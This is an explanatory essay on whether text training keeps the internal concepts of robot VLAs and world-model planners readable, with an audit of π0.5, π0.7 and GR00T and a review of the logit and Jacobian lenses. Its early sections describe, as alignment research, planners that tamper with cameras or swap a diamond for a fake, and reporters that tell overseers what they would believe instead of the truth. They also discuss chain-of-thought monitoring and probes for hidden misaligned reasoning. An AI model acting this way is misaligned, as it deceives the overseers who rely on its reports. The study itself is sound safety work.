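# Does training on text keep the internal concepts of robot and world-model planners readable?

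## The problem of reading a planner's concepts, and why language might help

Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI system's internal model correspond to the human concepts people use to state goals or ask questions. It matters most for systems that plan. A planning system uses a model of its surroundings to predict the outcome of each available plan, then carries out the plan with the best predicted outcome. People have to specify what counts as best, and they do so in their own terms, such as "the cup is on the shelf" or "nobody got hurt". But the system's model consists of numbers adjusted by training, with no labels to show which of them correspond to those concepts.

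A household robot could plan with a model that takes the current camera stream and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the robot carried those actions out. People rate some sample videos for tidiness, and a second network learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences to find the one whose predicted video gets the highest rating. That rating depends only on the video, not on the room itself. A plan that turns the camera towards the one tidy corner therefore rates as highly as a plan that tidies up, and if tidying is hard, the search may well find the camera plan first.

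To predict that footage correctly, the model had to account for the turned camera. So the fact that would disqualify the plan is probably somewhere in the model's latents, the vectors of numbers that represent part of its input, state or plan. A designer who knew which latents held that fact, and how to read them, could score plans by the state of the room. Language models have made this kind of reading look easier than it used to. Systems that control robots or simulate scenes learn only partly from text, and how much of this readability they keep is an open question.

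### Diamonds inside a model

The classic illustration is in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas. It describes the task of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is deliberately easy to define, since a program can measure diamond by counting every carbon atom that has covalent bonds to four others, and nobody has to settle what people value. Even if the agent has unlimited computing power, the programmers face two obstacles. They may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, so their definition of carbon could rest on incorrect physics. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it inside the agent's model.

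The entry explains the problem using AIXI-tl, an idealised agent whose hypotheses about its environment are all the computer programs below a fixed length and running time. Each program takes the agent's actions and outputs predicted sense data, such as the bits from a webcam. The only part of a program the programmers understand is its output, which has to match the webcam's format. Even if the best predictor contained an atom-by-atom simulation of the room, there would be no general rule for counting diamonds from its working memory. The programmers can therefore only give the agent goals about its sense data, and an agent whose goal is to see diamonds can achieve it by having pictures of them put in front of its webcam.

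Fixing the representation in advance does not help much. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they allow only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms and every carbon atom is an object of type 6. A utility function can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 objects that are bound to four others. When the agent meets experimental results that classical atoms cannot explain, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. A sensible person would instead conclude that carbon had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this reinterpretation utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it.

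The example involves new physics, but according to the entry, the problem will probably arise earlier and from a more ordinary cause, when the agent finds a more efficient way to encode diamonds and the old pointer no longer refers to anything. Further training can likewise break any tool fitted to a neural network's earlier latents.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment that the puzzle comes partly from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write its definition by hand into one particular model of the world, which everyone agrees won't work. A system that has learned from its perceptions what a word refers to could use the same learning to find the referent again under a new physics. Christiano granted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world. His objection is directly relevant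 to language models, because nobody tied the word "diamond" to one of their latents by hand.

### The vault

Christiano later restated the problem for systems that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its AI is a footage planner like the household robot. A predictor outputs what the camera will show after a given action sequence, people judge the predicted footage, and a search picks the actions. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano,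 Cotra and Xu want a better solution because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes attaching a second output, the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those in the hope that it generalises to the rest. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

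This training can produce two very different reporters. Suppose the predictor's model records what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A direct translator finds the diamond among the recorded positions and reports which of the person's categories its position falls under. A human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted footage would believe, without using the recorded positions.

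Some notation shows why training cannot separate the two reporters. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state under some plan, *v*(*z*) the footage it predicts, *c*(*z*) the correct translation of that state into human terms, and *h*(*v*) what a person concludes from footage *v*. (The person also sees the action sequence, but this makes no difference when it is too complicated to follow.) The direct translator answers *c*(*z*) and the human simulator answers *h*(*v*(*z*)). In every training case the footage reveals the truth, so *c*(*z*) = *h*(*v*(*z*)), and both reporters have the same error. Now let *z*₁ be a state in which the diamond is on its pedestal, and *z*₂ a state in which a robber has taken it and left a screen that shows it in place. Asked whether the diamond is there, the human simulator must answer "yes" in both cases because *v*(*z*₁) = *v*(*z*₂), while the direct translator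 answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. If people made any mistakes in labelling the training data, the human simulator reproduces them and fits the data better than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues try a series of repairs and find a counterexample to each. One is to favour simple reporters, because a direct translator needs only a dictionary while a human simulator needs a whole model of a person. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complex. If the predictor works at the level of atoms or fields, translating its state into "how many people are in the room" could take a longer description than the model of a person does. Another repair penalises reporters that depend on the final footage, since the diamond's location should be available earlier in the computation. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the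 diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor's computation shows that no human will believe there was a theft well before it shows whether there was one, and a bad reporter can base its answer on that. Limiting the reporter's computation looked more promising to them, but they left open whether it would work.

These are worst-case arguments, so a counterexample only has to be possible. The authors also use "ontology identification" more narrowly than Arbital does, for the special case of a predictor that does inference in a probabilistic model. They could not say whether that case makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They worried most about a messy mismatch, where the machine's internal categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like categories at all. They gave large language models as an example, and wrote that as these models improve, it will become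 less clear whether a model's words explain what it represents or only predict what a human would say.

### What language models offer

Even so, a language model gives the designer several advantages that AIXI-tl and the SmartVault do not. The most obvious is that people can state the goal in a sentence instead of writing a utility function over the network's latents. The network has learned from a vast body of text how "diamond" and "stolen" are used.

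Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why this text can be informative. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier systems, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has already written, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through words. Models trained on human writing tend to use words much as humans do, though nothing guarantees that people can understand them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result may stop favouring legible text, and newer architectures can reason in continuous latents without writing anything down. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026),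 such designs all lose a directly readable trace. Some of their reasoning may still be detectable, since the paper cites work by Ramjee in which a probe on the continuous states of a deliberately corrupted model detected misaligned reasoning while the output looked fine.

The simplest way to read a model's latents is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a human concept from them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews earlier findings of this kind, including directions in latent space that track truth and were found without labels, and takes them as a sign that relevant knowledge is often present before the output expresses it reliably. Language models can also be read through their last step, which converts a latent into scores for the words of a vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this link between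 latents and words to list what a latent disposes the model to say later, although the method cannot put most of the model's features into words.

None of this rules out a human simulator, since a network trained on human writing has been trained more than any other to predict what people would say. The narrower claim is that the network probably contains human concepts in a form that connects to words, and that the search for them can start from those words.

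### Planners that learn only partly from text

A hybrid planning system chooses actions by combining parts trained on text with parts trained on video, robot data or reward.

The most common kind in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images and text and produces text, and train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. The resulting model maps camera images and an instruction to movements. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes one popular method, in which developers reassign the least-used tokens in the VLM's vocabulary to robot actions, so the network outputs movements the same way it used to output words. Other designs keep the VLM as a backbone and add an action expert, a separate module that turns the backbone's latents into motor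 commands.

A language model can help a planner's search procedure predict or choose, and how readable the result is depends on which job it does. In *TESS* (2026), a planner for simulated household tasks, the language model writes a short Python function for each type of action, such as opening something or sitting down. Each function takes a graph of the objects in the scene and returns the graph as it should look after the action, and the planner searches with these functions. Anyone who reads Python can check what the system predicts will happen when it opens the fridge. *LaLa-World* (2026) uses a pretrained language model as the predictor itself. The model takes the instruction as text, together with latents from a vision network that stays fixed during training, and predicts the latents of future frames. Although the instruction is text, the prediction that the planner compares with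 its goal is a vector with no words in it.

*LaLa-World* is a latent world model. A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action, and a latent world model predicts future latents instead of pixels. The remaining kind of hybrid system is built around an interactive video world model, which does produce pixels. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates photorealistic scenes from text and image prompts, and a user can move around in them and change them in real time. Google opened it to subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Such a model doesn't choose actions by itself. Adding a search to it produces the footage planner again, with a far better predictor. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that the practical world models in robotics are mostly video generators, and stresses that they must respond correctly to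 actions, since a plausible video of the wrong action is of little use for control.

These kinds of system are becoming less distinct. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) surveys systems that predict the future and generate the action together. A robot may also run several models at once. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes a stack in which one model simulates environments, another interprets the scene and plans, and a VLA produces the movements.

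### Whether the tie to words lasts

A latent is language-grounded if training on text, such as captions, instructions or written reasoning, at least partly shaped it. The hopeful hypothesis is that this training ties latents to human concepts and that the tie lasts. A VLM that has learned from captions to tell cups from knives already has latents that separate the two. A robot that must obey "pick up the cup" needs the same separation, so robot training puts little pressure on the network to lose it. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes this sort of transfer as the premise of the whole VLA approach. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that, in its founders' own study of VLA internals, semantic representations survived robot training and were associated with reasoning about behaviour as well as about the instruction. Developers can also try to preserve the tie. *Beyond Data Scaling*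 (2026) mixes image captions into the robot data and protects the network's early layers from change, on the reasoning that captions continue to train the network on objects, attributes and spatial relations.

The opposing hypothesis is that the tie between latents and language weakens as video, action and reward training dominate. These kinds of training reward accurate predictions and successful movements, so a latent may drift into whatever form serves those goals best once training no longer checks it against words. *Don't Blind Your VLA* found that VLAs forget what they knew about domains missing from the robot data. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed a VLA called π0 through 30,000 steps of training on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, and measured how well its action latents matched the instructions. Success on unfamiliar tasks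 rose and fell with that match, while success on familiar tasks kept rising, so a developer who watched only the familiar tasks would not have noticed the match getting worse.

One experiment supports both sides. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) tested how well a VLM could still answer questions about images as it learned to control a robot. When trained by ordinary imitation of demonstrations, the model lost 94% of its accuracy within 10,000 steps. It kept about 65% of it when trained with a method that anchors the network to its original representations and links each movement to a word for its direction. The anchored model also controlled the robot better, with 71.9% success on a harder version of LIBERO, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training and 43.1% for a model with a frozen backbone. In this experiment, then, learning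 control did not require severe erosion of the model's original abilities, but preserving the backbone completely led to worse control.

But question answering only roughly measures what the latents contain. A network can lose the ability to output the word "cup" while its latents still distinguish cups from other objects, in a form its language output can no longer use. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) restores lost language abilities by merging the parameters of a VLA with those of a VLM, without further training. This would be surprising if robot training had completely rebuilt the network.

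Text may also matter less than both hypotheses assume, because a model may learn the right concepts from the world itself. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that a latent model trained without text can recover the true variables of its environment up to a linear transformation, provided that those variables have a Gaussian distribution and change in a suitably regular way. *DSReg* (2026) points out that this can still leave the variables mixed together. Suppose the true variables are the positions of a cup and a knife, and the model learns their sum and their difference. A linear probe can recover the cup's position exactly, but someone who tries to move the cup by raising the sum two units, while leaving the difference unchanged, will move both the cup and the knife one unit. Good planning doesn't show that a model has found the right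 variables either, as *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes of earlier latent planners. Text could help a model separate these variables, since people have separate words for cups and knives.

### Four tests

It is hard to settle which hypothesis is right as long as "readable" can mean anything from a successful probe to a safe robot. Here, a reader is any tool that turns latents into statements people can check, such as a probe, a vocabulary-based method or a trained captioner. Ontology identification is tractable for a given system and concept if at least one reader passes four tests.

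A tool that reads a system's concepts must decode them without supplying the answer itself. A captioner trained on human descriptions may report a cup on the table because cups are usually on tables. A powerful enough probe can work out a concept from raw visual detail left in the latents. Either output can be true and still reveal little about how the system represents the scene.

The system must also use the concepts that researchers decode from it. A robot's latents may encode that a glass is fragile even though its grip never depends on that information. Researchers usually check for this dependence with activation patching, in which they replace latents in one run with latents from another and see whether the behaviour changes. Whether VLAs use the concepts they encode is much less settled than whether those concepts can be decoded. The Physical AI Safety Institute found that semantic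 representations survive, but it adds that how they combine with the robot's action vocabulary remains poorly understood.

The concept also has to survive further training. A developer who fits a reader to a VLM and then trains the model on robot data, or by reinforcement learning, needs to know whether the concept is still in the latents and whether the old reader still detects it. If the concept remains but the old reader fails, someone has to fit and validate a new one.

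Finally, the reading must stay correct when a planner searches for plans that the reader rates highly. A reader that is right about 99.9% of plans is wrong about a thousand in a million candidates, and the search will favour any of those that the reader wrongly scores highest. The SmartVault's human simulator would do well on every plan that people can follow, but the search would still select the plan with the screen in front of the camera.

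## Finding which parts of a system were shaped by text

The first step in judging whether a planner is still readable is to examine an account of how its developers trained it, which doesn't require access to its latents. A hybrid planning system has several components, and text may have shaped only some of them. An auditor lists the components and records, for each one, the loss that trained it (the measure of error that training reduces), whether text served as an input, as a target or not at all, and whether its weights stayed frozen in later stages.

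A frozen component turns the same input into the same latents as before, so it keeps whatever grounding it had, and a reader fitted to it earlier should still work. If the weights kept changing, the auditor also has to find out which losses changed them. Training computes an error at the output and sends corrections, called gradients, backwards through every connected component. An error in the movement of an arm can therefore change the weights of the language model that processes the instruction, unless the developers block the path.

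### Why a target constrains more than an input

A VLM trained to caption pictures of cups and knives must separate the two in its latents, because training corrects every caption that mixes them up. A robot given the instruction "pick up the cup" outputs a movement, so training corrects it only when the movement is wrong. If the operator picked up the cup in every demonstration at a particular table, the network can produce the right movement there without using the instruction.

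A little information theory makes the difference exact. Let *T* be the text a model has to produce, *Z* the latent it produces the text from, and *L* the average cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. However good the rest of the network is, *L* cannot fall below *H*(*T*|*Z*), the uncertainty about the text that remains once *Z* is known. The information that the latent carries about the text is therefore at least

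*I*(*T*; *Z*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*Z*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *L*.

A low loss on predicting text *T* guarantees that the latent *Z* contains information about the text. When text is the input and an action *A* is the target, the same inequality gives a lower bound on *I*(*A*; *Z*). It then guarantees only that *Z* contains whatever information from the instruction the model needs to get the action right, and the model needs none if the scene always comes with the same action.

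The guarantee is only that the information is present, in any form. An early layer could satisfy it by passing on the raw image. Near the output, the form is more constrained, because a single linear step has to turn the last latent into scores for words.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) note in *π0.7* that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on that data will often ignore language there. Their table-clearing demonstrations always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, so they had to ask for the reverse to find out whether the model was following the instructions.

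But text inputs constrain a model when they carry information it cannot get elsewhere. The training data for π0.7 include failures, so its developers add labels to the prompt that give the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake in that segment. Two recordings of the same task in the same kitchen can show different movements, and the labels help to predict which. A version trained without the labels did worse on all the tasks in the comparison, which included making espresso and folding laundry. So π0.7 very likely represents something that correlates with the label "mistake". But that representation only has to distinguish the movements in those segments, so it may differ greatly from what a person means by the word.

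### Movements as vocabulary tokens

RT-2 and OpenVLA, two earlier VLAs, have the simplest design to audit because they have no separate action module. They take the instruction as input and output movements as vocabulary tokens, each of which stands for a small range of movement along one dimension. The same cross-entropy loss scores movement tokens and words, but a token for a small turn of the wrist has no linguistic content. An auditor who finds "next-token prediction" in a paper therefore still has to check what the tokens stood for.

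The same caution applies to inputs. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the robot's joint positions as text tokens, but few people would count learning from those tokens as training on language.

In this design, text remains a training target only if the developers keep mixing ordinary text data into the robot training. Black and colleagues cite RT-2 among the earlier systems that did so, and report that this mixing can help a robot handle new objects and unfamiliar backgrounds.

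### Action experts and flow matching

Generating tokens one at a time is slow for a robot that needs fifty commands a second, so later designs use an action expert, which produces a whole chunk of movement at once. *π0* (2024) attaches a randomly initialized action expert with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters.

The usual loss for such a module is flow matching. Let *x*₁ be the demonstrated chunk of movement, written as a list of numbers, and *x*₀ a list of random noise of the same length. Training draws a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

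*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁.

The expert receives this mixture, the value of *t*, and *o*, the backbone's latents for the images and the instruction. It outputs a velocity *v*. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the loss as

*L* = E ‖ *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *o*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀) ‖²,

where E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of *t*. In words, the expert sees a movement partly buried in noise and has to give the direction and distance from the noise to the movement. Take a movement that consists of one number. If the noise is −1, the demonstrated value is 3 and *t* is 0.25, the mixture is 0 and the correct answer is 4. On a real robot there is no demonstration to mix in, so the expert starts from pure noise and moves a small step at a time in the direction it predicts. In π0.5 it takes ten steps.

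This target contains no words, so text can affect the loss only through *o*, and only where it helps predict the movement. If two latents require the same movement, the loss doesn't train the expert to distinguish them, even if one represents a fragile glass and the other a sturdy one. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the action module inherits its grounding entirely from the backbone. That seems right about the source of the grounding, but it doesn't establish how much of that grounding the module takes up.

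#### π0.5 and its successor

In π0.5, the backbone and the action expert are two transformers with 18 layers each, and the expert is half as wide. They are connected only through attention, the operation by which a transformer draws information from other latents. The expert attends to the backbone's latents but not the reverse, so nothing the expert computes can change the backbone's latents for the movement in progress. A reader attached to the backbone therefore shows what information was available to the expert, which may be much more than the expert used.

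Black and colleagues train the model in two stages. For the first 280,000 steps, the backbone trains without the expert and learns to predict tokens for captions, answers to questions about images, object locations, and subtask labels such as "pick up the pillow". It also learns to predict movements, which a compression scheme called FAST turns into tokens. They then add the expert and train for another 80,000 steps, minimising the cross-entropy loss plus ten times the flow-matching error. They keep web data and subtask labels here to preserve the model's abilities with images and text.

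The finished robot works in two steps as well. Given the observation *o* and the user's instruction ℓ, the model first writes a subtask *s*, and the expert then produces the movement *a*:

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) π(*s* | *o*, ℓ).

The instruction affects the movement only through the subtask. Given "clean the bedroom", the model produces the text "pick up the pillow", having been trained on subtasks that people supplied as targets. Few other designs place text so prominently between the request and the movement.

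With a combined loss of this kind, the flow-matching error can also update the backbone. π0.7 prevents this by stopping the expert's gradients before they reach the backbone, so only token prediction trains the backbone. The expert, which now has 860 million parameters to the backbone's 4 billion, still takes all the backbone's latents as input. Unlike a frozen backbone, this one changes as it learns to predict FAST tokens, so a reader fitted to the original VLM could fail on it.

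One comparison suggests that the form of the loss matters separately from the presence of text. Black and colleagues trained π0, π0.5 and an intermediate model on the same robot data. The intermediate model used FAST tokens as well as flow matching, but no web data or subtask labels. It followed instructions much more often than π0 and only slightly less often than π0.5. Predicting movements as tokens evidently accounted for much of the improvement, without any text as a target. An auditor who recorded only the role of text would have put the intermediate model in the same class as π0. The experiment measured whether the robot chose the object it was told to choose, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the latents are readable.

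Web data made a narrower difference. When trained without it, π0.5 did about as well at household chores such as putting dishes in the sink, but significantly worse when it had to pick out a named object of a kind missing from the robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Black and colleagues conjecture that the web data supplied broad knowledge of physical objects. Because that data combines images with text, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from the words.

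#### GR00T N1.7

NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 keeps its backbone and action module further apart. The backbone is a VLM called Cosmos-Reason2-2B, and the action module is a 32-layer transformer. Its layers alternate between self-attention over the module's own latents and cross-attention to the backbone's latents. By default, only every fourth layer attends to the latents at the positions of the instruction's words, so at most eight layers do.

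This gives an auditor more specific places to look than π0.5 does, because the words can directly influence the output only through those layers. The remaining cross-attention layers read the latents at image positions. If the backbone lets image positions attend to the words, these latents may also contain information about the instruction, and a test that interferes only with the word positions would miss part of the instruction's influence.

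#### Text that disappears before deployment

A model's outputs are a poor guide to its training. *VLAFlow* (2026), a framework for comparing ways of training VLAs, lets developers add auxiliary tasks during training, but the deployed model only generates movements. Because the extra tasks add no computation once the robot is running, the need for speed gives developers little reason to avoid text targets. A robot that never produces language may still have a backbone that learned from millions of captions.

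### Models that predict images or latents

World models need their own rows in the audit. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey, define one as a system that estimates

*p*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and an action. Text does not appear in the definition. Where a particular world model uses text, its designers added it.

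A text-conditioned video generator takes text as an input and is trained to produce a set of frames. π0.7 contains a similar, well-documented model that generates single images instead of videos. Given the current camera views and a subtask such as "open the fridge door", it generates images of what the cameras should show when the subtask is complete. The robot's policy then receives these images as subgoals. The developers started from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can interpret, generate and edit images, and trained it further with flow matching, applied here to images instead of movements.

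Text probably constrains this model more than it constrains an action expert. The same kitchen appears in training with many different subtasks, and the whole door looks different in a picture of an open fridge than in one of a closed fridge. Ai and colleagues found that the quality of the subtask labels strongly affected picture quality, especially how accurately the labels marked where each subtask began and ended. This would be unlikely if the model ignored its text input. Even so, the instruction shapes the latents only to the extent that it changes the picture. If the medicine and sweets bottles look alike, "move the medicine" and "move the sweets" could lead to identical training.

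A latent world model trained on video alone has text in neither role. An encoder turns each frame into a latent *z*, a predictor *P* estimates the next latent, and training reduces an error such as

‖ *P*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *z*ₜ₊₁ ‖².

The training error compares two vectors that the model itself produces. Designers add a safeguard because the encoder could otherwise bring the error to zero by mapping every frame to the same vector. Any human concepts in the latents must have come from regularities in the video. LaLa-World uses a language model as its predictor, but it adds text only as an input.

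We can't tell which of these rows a system belongs in from its label in the literature alone. Zidan and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2 together as products of self-supervised pretraining, in which the data supply their own targets, but systems that fit this description can use text in quite different ways. Genie 4 takes text prompts, so text is at least an input there. Product names don't help much either, since NVIDIA uses "Cosmos" for both its world-model platform and the VLM that serves as GR00T's backbone.

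### The audit as a table

The last column below is a prediction based on each component's training, which readers can check and experiments can test. "Inherited" means that the component started from a VLM and that later training did not specifically reinforce its connection to words.

| Component | Training signal | Role of text | Expected grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM before robot training | Token prediction on text about images | Input and target | Strong |
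| Backbone that outputs action tokens (RT-2, OpenVLA) | Token prediction on movements | Input; also a target if text data stay in the mixture | Inherited; renewed only by text data |
| π0 backbone | Flow-matching error arriving through the expert | Input | Inherited, and exposed to drift |
| π0.5 backbone | Token prediction on text and movements, later with flow-matching error | Input and target | Strong for objects and subtasks |
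| π0.7 backbone | Token prediction on text and movements; the expert's gradients stop at the boundary | Input and target | Strong, with one source of drift removed |
| Action expert in π0.5 and π0.7 | Flow matching on movements | Arrives through the backbone's latents | Weak; limited to distinctions that change the movement |
| GR00T N1.7 action module | Flow matching on movements | Enters directly in every fourth layer | Weak; most likely near those layers |
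| π0.7 subgoal-image model | Flow matching on images | Input | Moderate, for differences visible in the picture |
| Latent world model trained on video alone | Error in predicted latents | None | None from text |

The backbones are readable, while the modules that move the robot are hard to interpret. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know why a robot did something, because the backbones only influence its movements indirectly.

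### How much of the training is text

If non-text data are coming to dominate training, the favourable rows of the table could get worse even where text remains a target. Published figures do not directly show whether this shift is happening.

Black and colleagues report that 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training π0.5 did not come from mobile robots doing household tasks. This figure is the one most likely to mislead, because it combines web and text data with all the data from other robots, including arms fixed to tables in homes and a large collection from laboratories. The remaining 2.4% corresponds to about 400 hours of recordings in roughly 100 homes.

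Ai and colleagues list the sources of π0.7's training data but not the share each contributes. The sources include demonstrations, robots running on their own, videos of people filmed from their own viewpoint, questions about images, video captions and plain text. The developers include subgoal images in 25% of the training examples and drop the subtask text from 30% of those, because the picture often conveys the same thing in more detail. About 7.5% of all examples therefore have a picture in place of a written subtask.

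Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware, describes the training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data, without giving proportions.

There is some evidence that non-text data are growing. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had pre-trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video. However, this is a company's press release about one model, and the number of video hours doesn't show how much text accompanied them. π0.7 provides further evidence. Its developers argue that some of what a robot needs to know is hard to express in language, such as what a cleanly folded T-shirt looks like, and they added subgoal images partly for this reason.

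But π0.7 also uses more text than its predecessors. Earlier models in the series received a short task description, while π0.7 also receives detailed subtask labels and quality labels. Its developers also train it to caption videos, including their own robot recordings. Adding video can therefore add text targets, if the video is captioned.

Shares of the training data would be only a rough measure of influence. In π0.5, the flow-matching error has a weight of ten in the second stage, which multiplies the effect of every movement example. In π0.7, the expert's error doesn't affect the backbone, whatever share of the data it comes from, although the movement tokens still affect it. An auditor who could get only one fact from a developer should probably ask which losses reach the backbone.

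### Systems in use now

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA, of the same name, on November 10. On-Device 2, from July, builds on Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models. It takes text as an input but outputs only numbers for the robot's movements. Its model card lists this as a safety advantage because the model can't write harmful text, but the model also can't answer questions about what it is doing.

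The card recommends pairing such a model with a separate embodied reasoning model for safety judgements that depend on meaning. Google DeepMind (2026) released one in the same month, Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM based on Gemini 3.5 Flash that outputs text. The two models are separate networks, so the audit gives each its own row. If the reasoning model writes that a pan is hot, that is not evidence that the VLA represents the heat, because the weights that produced the words do not move the arm.

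π0.7, released in April 2026, is the latest model that Physical Intelligence has named. The company now also sells access to its models, and the arrangement adds a stage that no research paper describes. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload their own recordings, train a model further on the company's computers, and run the result through a hosted service. Then they look at the failures and collect more data. Almond, a firm that makes two-armed robots, spent four days on this loop and got a model that smooths the edges of parts for the robot itself.

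Almond's model was therefore last trained on Almond's own data. An audit of the model the company started from would not cover that training, so it could not show whether text was still a target in those four days or which weights changed. Physical Intelligence also says it can update the underlying models rapidly, so auditors have to specify which version they examined.

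## Choosing a reading method that is valid for the model

Checking the audit's predictions requires a reading method. Most of these methods come from research on language models and depend on how those models are built. On a VLA, some fail with an obvious error. The more worrying ones still produce plausible words and numbers, but these no longer mean what they did on a language model.

### How readers work on a language model

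A transformer language model keeps a running latent at each token of its input, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, the unembedding *W*, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens takes this last step early. For a latent *h* from an intermediate layer, it computes

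lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)),

where norm is the model's own final rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then look at the few most probable words. The method needs no training. It makes sense because, as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, so early latents lie in the same space as late ones. But an early layer may encode "cup" along one direction that later layers convert into another, and then the lens shows nonsense.

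The Jacobian lens corrects for this conversion. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when each number in an input changes slightly. For each layer ℓ they calculate

*J* = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ],

where E is the average over a thousand prompts, all token positions *t* and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The lens is then softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)), and the logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing. Averaging filters out what one prompt happens to do with a concept and leaves the model's general tendency to put it into words.

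In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word at a range of layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout changed from "nine" to "seven" in later layers, although the model was still only copying the sentence. A similar list of words for a planner's layers would be very useful to an auditor.

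The list is incomplete, though. The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next output word. A small set of lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of a latent's variance.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which concepts the averaging favours. For a direction *v* in the latent space, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

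‖*J v*‖ = *a*(*v*) × *ρ*τ(*v*) × *ρ*c(*v*).

Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a small push along *v* has on the final latents. The other two factors, both between 0 and 1, measure how steady that effect is across later tokens (*ρ*τ) and how similar it is across contexts (*ρ*c). If a push has large but opposite effects in two contexts, the average is zero and the lens detects nothing, so the lens can easily miss a concept whose effect depends on the situation.

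*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found such gaps in the open model Gemma-3-4B-it. The Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second among all words at that country's token, from the first layer on. When the model had to give the opposite of a word, the lens ranked that word only about 200th at its own token at layer 4. The word was still in the latent, because replacing the whole latent with one from a prompt about another word changed the answer 80% of the time. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, which fits Ostrow and colleagues' account. Many words that matter for a household robot, such as "flat", have many senses.

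A word can also be readable at a position where the model doesn't use it. When Gemma is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is readable both at "Dallas" and at the position where Gemma gives the answer. Across questions of this kind, Zahedi and colleagues redirected the answer in 92–98% of cases by swapping the state or country at the city's token, but the model did not use the information at the answer position. A good score also does not guarantee a meaningful readout. In the failed replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens had the top score at 7 of 11 layers, but its top words across all prompts were only nine distinct tokens, all filler.

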